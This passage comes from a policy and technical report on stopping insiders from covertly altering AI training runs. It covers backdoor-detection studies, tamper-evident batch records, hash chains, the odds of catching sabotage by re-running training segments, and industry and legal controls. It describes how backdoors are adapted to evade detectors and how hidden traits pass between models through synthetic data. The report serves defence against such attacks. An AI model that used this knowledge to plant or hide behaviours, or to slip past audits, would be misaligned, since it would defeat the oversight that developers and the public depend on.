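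The most successful white-box comparison so far is in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026). The paper compares a 4-billion-parameter model with versions that contained backdoors. Its best method measures how the weights changed and translates the change into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

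An auditor could not expect to do quite as well. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out from lists for every layer of the model. The researchers also trained clean models on the same prompts, which showed that two of their apparent detections were false. In those cases, the method had detected only that the model had been trained, which is true of any new version. No single method withstood every alteration designed to evade it.

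*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method gave a positive signal for every backdoored model tested, and when the researchers adapted a backdoor to avoid the method, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. If that holds for larger models, a company could test checkpoints during a training run instead of waiting for the finished model.

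Real post-training would make all these comparisons harder. Researchers usually alter their test models in one narrow way, so the alteration accounts for most of the difference between versions. A commercial model changes in thousands of approved ways between versions, and the auditor has to distinguish the unapproved change from all of these.

The earlier version must also be free of the undisclosed change. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours that were already in the model on which they trained their add-on. The altered models described these behaviours in only 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behaviours were added later. If a researcher made an undisclosed change in March and the auditor compares the June model with the April one, the auditor may miss the change. To choose a suitable earlier version, the auditor needs a reliable record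 of which checkpoint came from which run.

### Detectors that did well until the test changed

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019. Its teams developed detectors for backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

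The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is quick, but it works less well as models get larger. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it needs a lot of computing power. According to the report, these traditional methods are unworkable for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs. The report also found that clean models pick up accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector can mistake for a planted backdoor.

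A detector's past scores can be a poor guide to how well it will find less reliable backdoors. In a round with language models, four teams' detectors ranked every altered model above every clean one. The backdoors in that round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. When the organisers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly the level of guessing.

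Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors reduced the detectors' scores only slightly. But the report also describes teams tuning their detectors to the features of each round, which is a more general problem. An AI company would have the same problem, because it could test a detector on altered models it had made itself but could not know whether a dishonest employee's alteration would resemble them.

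### Whether product tests can replace process control

For black-box audits, these experiments support the drug regulators' view that product tests cannot replace process control. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty, and that an audit detects such loyalties 5 percent of the time and never flags a clean model. A model that passes still has a 0.95 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, down from 1 percent, so passing is almost no evidence that the model is clean. An audit with a 58 percent detection rate would lower the chance to 0.42 percent. That reduction is useful, but Sheshadri and colleagues' tools did that well only on their easier models.

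White-box tests fit the manufacturing view less well. A drug laboratory destroys the tablets it tests, but an auditor can examine every weight in a model as often as necessary without damaging it. If the methods from late 2026 work on large commercial models, product testing could become much stronger for AI than it is for medicines. So far, researchers have mostly shown them working on small models with a single planted behaviour.

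The data check is a form of process control, since it tests an ingredient before use, as drug plants do with each incoming lot. It found poisoned material without information about whom the loyalty favoured, whereas the black-box audits never succeeded without that information. The two results are not directly comparable, because the data check's result counts transcripts and the audits' result counts attempts to get an admission. A data check covers only the files someone submits, so it needs something like a signed data manifest to show that the training run used those files and no others.

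None of these experiments tested process controls such as dual sign-off or audit trails in AI training. They show that audits of finished models miss a lot, but not that records would catch what the audits miss. The Kaketsuken and Able Laboratories cases show that people can falsify records or leave them unread. Model audits have the advantage of not depending on the honesty of the people who trained the model. Banerjee and Aarne treat data checks, model audits and secure infrastructure as complements, and Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough.

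Records can also make an audit more effective, because what the auditors mainly lacked was a suspicion to test. If a log shows that a run loaded an unapproved file of political conversations, the auditor can read the file, see which politicians are named in it and question the model about each of them. That would move the audit from level 1 towards level 4, and the file might be better evidence than any of the model's answers.

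## What a batch record for a training run would contain

A log gives auditors a lead only if it covers everything that went into the training run and nobody has rewritten it since. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers have already built most parts of such a record, usually for other purposes, such as protecting software downloads or checking scientific claims. An AI company could combine them into something close to a drug plant's batch record.

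### Ten fields and who fills them in

Suppose a company approves a post-training run that adds 5,000 tutoring conversations to 395,000 existing examples. The table shows a possible batch record for this run, with invented figures.

| Field | Example entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved specification | One pass through 400,000 examples, in batches of 200 | The researcher writes it, and the system locks it on approval |
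| Code version | A hash covering the training code, the scoring code and the software libraries | The system that launches the run |
| Settings | All 340 values that the code read, two of them different from the last approved run | The launch system |
| Data manifest | 214 files, with the hash, origin and approver of each | The data store, and the run checks each hash as it loads the file |
| Random seeds | Three numbers, drawn after approval | A generator outside the researcher's control |
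| Machines | 64 GPUs of one type, with their software versions | The computing cluster |
| Checkpoint hashes | One every 100 steps, 20 in all | The training system |
| Restarts and manual interventions | A restart at step 1,140, after a machine failed | The cluster logs the event, and the engineer adds the reason |
| Evaluation results | Scores and stored answers from every attempt | The evaluation system |
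| Named approvers | Two reviewers, with the time and the hash of the files each one examined | The reviewers, through their own accounts |

People supply only the plan, the reasons and the approvals for the batch record. A researcher should not be able to write or edit anything that a machine can report. Kaketsuken's staff could forge its paper records because they also kept them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for AI developers, recommends keeping logs in storage that nobody can alter and restricting who may start or modify training. *Development-time threats*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, recommends that different people write, review and deploy the materials that shape a model after pre-training, including reward functions.

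The specification allows a check like a drug plant's yield calculation. A pass through 400,000 examples in batches of 200 should take 2,000 steps. If the run took 2,010 steps, it processed 2,000 more examples than planned, and somebody has to explain the excess.

The data manifest has to cover the contents of the data. OWASP warns that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, somebody can change the material at an address after approval without changing the list. Banerjee and Aarne would also log every filter and transformation applied to the data, so that investigators can find which step introduced a problem.

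A random seed is a starting number from which software generates its "random" choices, such as the order of the training examples. A researcher who can choose the seed could try many and keep the one with the most convenient result. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a developer to commit to a seed in advance and later prove that it was used. The order of the examples can also change if a run restarts on fewer machines. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) introduces a tool that keeps each batch identical regardless of the number of GPUs.

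Restarts and manual interventions are the events most like a drug maker's deviations, and every large run has some. They deserve the closest review because colleagues expect changes at a restart and may not notice an undisclosed one. Before loading a checkpoint, the system should compare its hash with that of the last checkpoint saved. If the hashes differ, the system should stop until a second person approves the replacement.

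### A chain that exposes later edits

A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite a log unnoticed. Each entry gets a value calculated from its own contents and from the previous entry's value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is a hash function. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the number in the record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 500. Suppose the run loaded 215 files although the plan allowed 214, and somebody later edits the first entry to hide the extra file.

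| Entry | Record | Original value | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run loads 215 files (edited to 214) | 715 | 714 |
| 2 | An engineer restarts the run at step 1,140 | 305 | 274 |
| 3 | The run ends at step 2,000 | 455 | 494 |

The edit changes every later value, including the last. A researcher who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain to make it consistent, but it would end in 494, and anyone who had noted down 455 would know the log had changed. The company therefore has to send the latest value somewhere the researcher cannot reach, such as the security team or an outside auditor. If it does so once an hour, the researcher can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being detected.

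The toy function makes an edit easy to hide. For example, changing the restart in entry 2 to step 1,171 would bring the second value back to 305. Real hash functions produce far longer values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same value.

The chain preserves entries whether or not they are true. If a program records 214 files while the run loads 215, every later value will be consistent with the false count. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a training ledger of this kind, acknowledges that checking the ledger does not show that the training was done correctly. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, which is another reason to have machines write the entries.

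### Signing the record and the model

Software companies have a similar problem, because the program that customers download may not match the code that engineers reviewed. SLSA, a software security standard, addresses this by requiring provenance, a record of how the program was built. Its Build track has four levels. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires provenance and mainly guards against mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the provenance, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to be hardened, which guards against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for source code.

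A researcher's own write-up of a training run would be roughly level 1, and a record signed by the company's shared computing cluster would be level 2. But a researcher's best opportunity to make an undisclosed change comes during the run, so a company worried about insiders needs the equivalent of level 3, where the person who starts the run cannot interfere with the system that signs the record.

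*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adapts this approach to language models using in-toto, a standard format for signed statements about how software was built. Its list of training claims covers the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run times, and ties them to the hash of the finished model. The list omits manual interventions and approvers, which a drug inspector would expect to see.

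Developers can already sign the finished model. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library for very large model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) standardized the signature format and reports that two large model repositories, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about a model as well.

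A signature shows that a model file has not changed since somebody signed it, which would stop a person from swapping the model between training and release. It would not help if that person altered the training and then signed the resulting model, so the training system should sign the file and link the signature to the batch record.

### Re-running a sample of the run

A reviewer can test whether the entries are true by repeating part of the training. The reviewer loads a saved checkpoint, trains on the recorded data with the recorded code and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checks of this kind, with hashes to prove which data each stage used. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) pointed out that repeating an entire run would cost as much as the original,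 and suggested re-running selected segments.

Suppose a run has N segments, somebody altered m of them, and the reviewer re-runs k chosen at random. C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from N, and C(N − m, k) is the number of those choices that miss every altered segment. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

With 1,000 segments, re-running 30 adds about 3 percent to the computing cost.

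| Altered segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 100 | about 96% |

Re-running a sample is therefore a good way to catch a change that affects much of the run, such as altered scoring code or extra data mixed in throughout, but a poor way to catch a brief one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered segment, the reviewer would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000.

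The rest of the record can make up for some of this. The system can check the hash of every file against the manifest for the whole run, which takes little compute. It can also confirm that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, which would reveal a checkpoint swapped between segments. The reviewer should re-run every segment that follows a restart or a manual intervention, in addition to those chosen at random.

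Short runs are easier to re-run in full. The tutoring run has only 20 segments, and re-running all of them would double the compute for that stage, which is usually small compared with the compute for pre-training.

The researcher must not know in advance which segments the reviewer will choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying small scientific models, draws the segments only after the scientist has committed to the checkpoints by publishing a hash. Nguyen and colleagues noticed a weakness in making a fixed number of draws as the run proceeds, which is that a scientist who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Giving every segment an independent chance of being checked would avoid this.

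### Why honest runs disagree

A re-run often doesn't match the original exactly, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice. It would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel calculations and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

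These tiny differences soon grow. In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same seed had identical losses for the first two steps and different losses from the third step on. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, treats fixing the seed and getting bit-for-bit identical results as separate goals.

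One solution is to accept small differences. Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and reject the run if the result exceeds a limit. But for their image classifiers the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on how much honest re-runs varied. A high limit can let small alterations through, and in one case a segment passed even though the scientist had carried out only 35 of its 50 steps.

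The other solution is to make training deterministic, so that the same machines always produce the same bits. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard practice in industry. It reports that deterministic mode can cut the throughput of attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, by up to 37.9 percent. It also offers a schedule that recovers part of the loss. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end, so the slowdown is evidently tolerable at a large scale.

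Getting identical results on different kinds of hardware slows training much more than getting them on the same hardware. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. They had to fix the order of every sum, the rounding of every multiplication and the source of every random number, and training was about five times slower than with standard software. That slowdown may be acceptable when the goal is to convince the public. A company checking its own staff can re-run segments on the machines that did the original training, so it only needs results to be repeatable on those machines.

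Determinism makes bugs and hardware faults easier to find, which may persuade companies to pay for it. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues look for these problems by comparing training runs bit by bit, because overall measures such as the loss are too noisy to show where a problem began. Several of them work at ByteDance, where such a tool might have shortened the 2024 search by showing where a healthy run and a failing one first differed.

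### What the current systems catch, and what they cost

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical system so far. At every update, the system records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights, then signs the entry and adds it to a chain. It also replays a random 1 percent of updates while training continues. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory.

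They tested the system by adding, removing and replacing training sequences without declaring the changes. It almost always detected changes large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research on poisoning. But the changes were spread evenly through the run, and changes concentrated in fewer updates are harder to catch. If each update has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, a change that affects 250 updates has about a 92 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99^250), and a change confined to one update has a 1 percent chance.

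The system relies on a disguised program to sign the entries, and Liu and Sharma assume that the person running the training cannot forge or modify it. That is a big assumption when the person owns the machine. It is easier to accept inside a company, which can put the program on a computer its researchers cannot access.

Choi and colleagues had tried a method that needs less computation. A model briefly memorizes the examples it was just trained on, so a verifier can test whether a saved checkpoint was trained on a given example. But when Liu and Sharma tried the method, it could not reliably detect additional data, which is what a company would most want to find.

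In the *SciCheck* tests, Nguyen and colleagues re-ran ten segments of each training run, using small models with at most 500,000 parameters. This caught every run in which the scientist had corrupted some of the training labels or tampered with every update. But when the scientist had skipped the last tenth of the training and made up the records, 31 to 47 percent of the runs passed, depending on the type of model. A single altered segment would have had a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of being among the ten.

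They also trained detectors to spot suspicious patterns in statistics that the scientist supplied. When the scientist copied those statistics from genuine training, no detector did much better than chance. Checking one run in full took 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources of training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model to set up the detector. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A company with deterministic training probably wouldn't need the reference model.

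Storage is another constraint. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving some or all of a run's internal state at every step, but expect this to create major bottlenecks. A model with 100 billion parameters might need about 1.6 terabytes for each full checkpoint, including the values the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. Saving a full checkpoint at each of 100,000 steps would take 160,000 terabytes. Saving only a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint would take about 3 megabytes. A sensible compromise is to save a hash at every step, keep full checkpoints at the segment boundaries until the reviewer has drawn a sample, and then delete most of the checkpoints the sample doesn't need.

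Outsiders might prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for post-training, tied to records of where the data came from. Liu and Sharma think such methods are usually too slow to be practical. A company's own reviewers can look at the data instead.

### Harmful data that replays perfectly

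Re-running confirms only that the training followed the plan. If reviewers approve a harmful dataset, every re-run segment can still match the original bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that auditing their own model does not remove any bias but does let people know exactly which data could have caused it.

After somebody discovers a problem, investigators could still use the manifest to find the files responsible, see who proposed and approved them, and list every other model that used them.

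The trial-and-error part of post-training is harder to re-run because the model produces its own training material as it goes, so the record would need to include the model's answers and the score each one received. A reviewer could run the approved scoring program on a sample of those answers and check whether the scores match. If people did the scoring, a second group could re-score a sample, but some honest disagreement is inevitable. The *OPEN-1B* and *Training Witnesses* experiments both involved pre-training, so it is still unknown how well these methods work on trial-and-error training.

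### Research that changes every day

Full change control suits a drug plant's fixed process much better than research that changes daily. If a lab ran 500 experiments a week and each one needed 15 minutes of forms, filling them in would take 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs, before anyone reviewed them. Researchers would fill them in carelessly or run experiments somewhere else. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their security measures would slow researchers down and that this discourages companies from adopting them.

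Two levels of control would work best. For exploratory work, the launch system automatically records the code, settings, data hashes and the account that started the run, and nobody has to fill in a form or wait for approval. A run that will contribute to a release needs the full batch record, with an approved plan, two reviewers and a sample of re-run segments.

Nguyen and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their scientists explore freely, then publish a "blueprint" that fixes the data, model design, settings and procedure for one attempt. If the attempt fails, they explore again and publish a new blueprint, and the earlier ones stay on file. But they keep no record of the exploration itself. An AI company should keep one, since the sabotage at ByteDance affected what the company called a research project.

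Release runs need some flexibility too. The *OPEN-1B* run took 29.5 days, with 27.8 spent on training and the rest on correcting failures and other engineering problems. Engineers will bypass a committee if fixing a fault at night means leaving thousands of GPUs idle until it meets. A company could let two people on duty approve a repair, keep the checkpoint from just before it, and always re-run the segment that follows.

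### Where the boundary leaks

The two levels work only if everything that passes from exploration into a release run is checked, and something could get through unchecked in several ways.

The most obvious case is an experiment run under light logging that produces a model so good the company wants to release it. The safe course is to train the model again from approved inputs under full control. The company should make this a rule before it has a particular model in mind, because retraining is much harder to insist on when the original run cost millions of dollars than when it cost a few thousand.

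A batch record would also need to cover training data written by other models, though the reason is less obvious. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait generates text unrelated to that trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on the text. This works only if both models derive from the same base model, which is common within one company. If an experimental model had a hidden behaviour, it could pass that behaviour on through text that reviewers would find harmless. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to record which model wrote each synthetic example. Companies would also need to record how they trained that model, and keep the same records for any model that wrote its training data.

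A release run may also use tools that started as somebody's experiment, such as a program that filters web pages or scores answers. These tools affect the run without appearing in the data manifest. Companies can include them in the code version. They can also use what Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing, which means giving a filter samples it should reject and checking whether it still does.

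The batch record would also need to cover what the researcher learned from earlier experiments. Nguyen and colleagues say that their system does not verify how a scientist arrived at a blueprint. If a researcher used experiments to find a dataset with an unwanted side effect, then gave a false reason for adding it, the release run would still be flawless. The evidence would be in the experiment logs, so the researcher must not be able to delete them.

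A company can test the boundary by choosing a released model and tracing each input back through every dataset, checkpoint and tool until it reaches something that a named person approved or a point where the records stop. Somebody outside the training team should do this. The first attempt would probably find many gaps, most of them innocent, like the clerical discrepancies that Japanese drug makers reported in 2016. The company would have to close those before a suspicious gap could stand out.

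### Whether records would deter anyone

Even a record that catches only some changes might discourage people from trying to make undisclosed ones. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A company that checked half as often and punished twice as hard would therefore probably deter less, although the simplest theory of deterrence, in which people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment, predicts the same effect. Most of the criminological research concerns policing and prison sentences, so it is only a rough guide to how researchers at AI companies behave.

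An AI company has limited control over S and can raise p much more easily. Banerjee and Aarne think the threat of prosecution deters insiders to some extent. They add that American espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but no court seems to have decided whether computer-crime law covers employees who misuse access they were entitled to. ByteDance was still in court with its former intern two years after dismissing him.

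Linking each change to a named person also raises p. At ByteDance, login records alone could not establish who had altered the files. If every change goes through a personal account, the researcher knows beforehand that the trail will lead to one person. When an AI agent makes the change, the entry should identify both the agent and the person who gave it the task. Otherwise that person could blame the agent, just as someone using a shared login could blame another user.

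Random checks are more likely to catch a researcher who makes changes in several runs. One who alters ten segments in each of five runs has about a 22 percent chance of escaping detection in all five. The checks can deter only researchers who know about them, so a company should tell its staff that it re-runs segments and how often it finds something, but keep the choice of segments secret.

The threat of punishment would not deter some people. A person working for a foreign government might expect to leave the country before anyone looked, so checking before release matters more in their case than punishing them afterward. Researchers who take well-meant shortcuts hardly think about punishment, and a form that takes two minutes would probably change their behaviour more than a harsher penalty would.

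These checks also don't always provide strong enough evidence to justify severe punishment. The full *SciCheck* procedure wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for one type of model. At that rate, a company that checked 200 honest runs a year would have about nine false alarms. Deterministic training should prevent most of them, but a faulty GPU could still produce a mismatch. After a mismatch, the company should therefore do a second re-run on different machines of the same type before it questions the researcher.

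## What AI developers and governments require by late 2026

AI companies publish much more about how they stop people from stealing a model's weights than about how they stop employees from altering its training. Voluntary security guidance has begun to cover such changes, but the law barely covers them.

### Theft and alteration

Model weights are huge files, so a company can guard against theft by limiting how much data leaves its network and watching for large transfers. Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from altering a training run, because they can do that by changing a file or a setting on machines they use every day, without taking any data out.

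Two-person approval can help protect model weights from theft or catch undisclosed training changes, depending on what the two people have to approve. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, lists two-party authorisation and change management, which resemble drug-plant controls, as ways to protect weights from attackers other than governments. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would not stop one person from adding a dataset. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes an Anthropic plan for multi-party authorisation and mandatory code review in production. That could catch some undisclosed changes if it covers the code that trains models.

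Banerjee and Aarne argue that this imbalance exists across the whole field. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems unaltered) and availability (keeping a service running). Companies protect availability because outages cost them money. RAND has published a framework for protecting the confidentiality of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete advice.

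In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One common element is security for model weights, which METR describes as preventing access by unauthorised people. That description doesn't cover researchers who train the model, because they are authorised.

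### What the developers have published

Of those five companies, Anthropic seems to have the most specific public plan for watching its own training. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap names sabotage and manipulation of its models, as well as theft. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes a planned "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic would collect logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training processes or data that conflict with its Constitution, its public document on how its models should behave.

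This would be an audit trail with routine review, and the last item on the list is close to what someone investigating secret loyalties would look for. The AI might not recognise harmful data, though. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked. The log would still show who added the file. Anthropic also describes its roadmap goals as public targets it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments.

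OpenAI's framework mentions insiders more briefly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that safeguards be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". That covers a dishonest researcher in principle but does not specify a procedure. The passage the paper quotes from Google DeepMind's framework concerns internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, not misconduct by employees. Google's separate catalogue of safeguards, as noted earlier, does not include approval by a second person.

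Meta and xAI have published less that is relevant here. METR's comparison includes policies from both companies. After the 2025 Grok incidents, xAI made promises about prompts, not training.

A company that publishes nothing about its controls may still have them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report confidentially to regulators on insider threats, because a public description could help a malicious insider plan around the safeguards. Outsiders can't distinguish a company with a strict but undisclosed two-person rule for release runs from one with no rule.

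Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, every leading developer should be able to restrain malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the CEO. It specifically mentions unauthorised changes to models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

Banerjee and Aarne explain why such a rule would be hard to enforce. A senior leader can override security controls, and can pass off unusual access as a business need more easily than a junior researcher could. They cite Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about power without accountability. A second signature would restrain a chief executive only if it came from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, perhaps a board member or an outside examiner.

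### Whether the controls work

A published policy is evidence of what a company intends, but there is much less evidence of what happens in practice, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

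Anthropic's corrections are more informative than its assurances. On 7 April 2026 it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat its monitoring) had tested one key component, not the full system. Readers of the first version could easily have thought the whole system had passed.

In August, Anthropic made a more serious correction. It disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been missing from platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.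 The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But it concluded that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

Nobody altered a training run in that case, but it matters here because Anthropic admitted that its February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Developers commonly use such feedback in post-training, and a company can't put a control on a part of the pipeline it hasn't listed. An outside tip in April 2026 had also led Anthropic to confirm a separate failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors. To its credit, Anthropic published all this, and a competitor that has disclosed no failures has not necessarily had fewer.

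The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from employees. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) appeared in November, after US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people said staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Most of the company's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

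These complaints are about who could read the code, not who could change it. Read access helps a saboteur because it reveals which checks a change has to get past. But a company can let every engineer read a file and still require two people to approve an edit, and the story doesn't establish whether OpenAI required this.

### What security guidance asks for

RAND's limits on who may start or modify training would not stop an authorised researcher from acting alone. OWASP's AI verification standard is stricter because it requires a second person to authorise fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which makes up much of post-training.

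The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has come closest to a drug inspector's checklist. Its guidelines for auditors of model developers, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), have a whole section on change control, including a control called "Unauthorized Change Protection". An auditor who followed them would do roughly the following:

- Confirm that the company has an approved baseline for its code, training data, settings, weights and evaluation thresholds.
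- Pick recent or risky changes and trace each one from its approval to the exact versions of code and data, the training run, the evaluation results and the release.
- Check that training runs need approval, that duties in training are separated, and that an audit trail records who approved each launch.
- Test whether somebody without permission can start retraining a model.
- Check that the company has ways to detect departures from the baseline and alert the right people.

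The auditor also compares the company's list of models with its training-job logs. This could expose an undeclared run, much as a reagent ledger kept by another department might have exposed Kaketsuken.

The guidelines are voluntary, however, and recommend independent audits at least once a year. A developer that releases a model every few months could have several in use before an auditor looked at any, whereas a drug plant's quality unit reviews each batch before release. The guidelines are also long enough that an auditor could tick off most items from policies and interviews without tracing a single training run in detail, so the quality of the audit would depend on how many changes the auditor chose to trace.

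Banerjee and Aarne want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical advice on protecting AI systems throughout development. They also propose exercises in which security companies would try to poison leading models, and intelligence agencies would test the developers' infrastructure. A company would then learn how many of the planted changes its staff and systems caught, which is evidence that is now missing.

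### What the law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic's summary of its framework lists sabotage by AI, the protection of weights and the company's response to safety incidents, but not changes that its own researchers make to training.

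Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for these plans. This gives a company a reason to promise little. If it writes that two people approve every change to a release run, California can penalise it for skipping the second approval, whereas a promise of "appropriate controls" leaves it hardly anything to violate.

SB 53 comes closest to covering undisclosed changes in its definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. According to a legislative analysis of the bill reproduced in California Compute (2025), the definition includes unauthorised modification of a leading model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company discovered a week before release that a researcher had trained a secret loyalty into its model, and nobody had been hurt, that part of the definition would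 not apply and the company might not have to tell anyone. Under GMP, making the change without approval would itself be a violation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, is somewhat closer. Delaney and colleagues quote a requirement to "protect against insider threats", including sabotage by models. Companies that sign the code must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, and those that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. The quoted provisions cover a dishonest researcher but do not mention approval or records of training changes.

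The EU has powers similar to a drug regulator's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

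The newest US federal measure is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI's parent SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadline carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what they are supposed to check.

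Those standards are the best near-term opportunity to cover undisclosed training changes, which neither the state laws nor the EU code seems to treat as offences in themselves. A single rule that nobody may alter a release run without a record and another person's approval would help considerably. The accord would still have no legal force, but an auditor could check whether a company followed the rule.

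### Resident evaluators and drug inspectors

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It set out the terms that month in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with drug inspection.

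| | Drug inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to inspect, sometimes without warning | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
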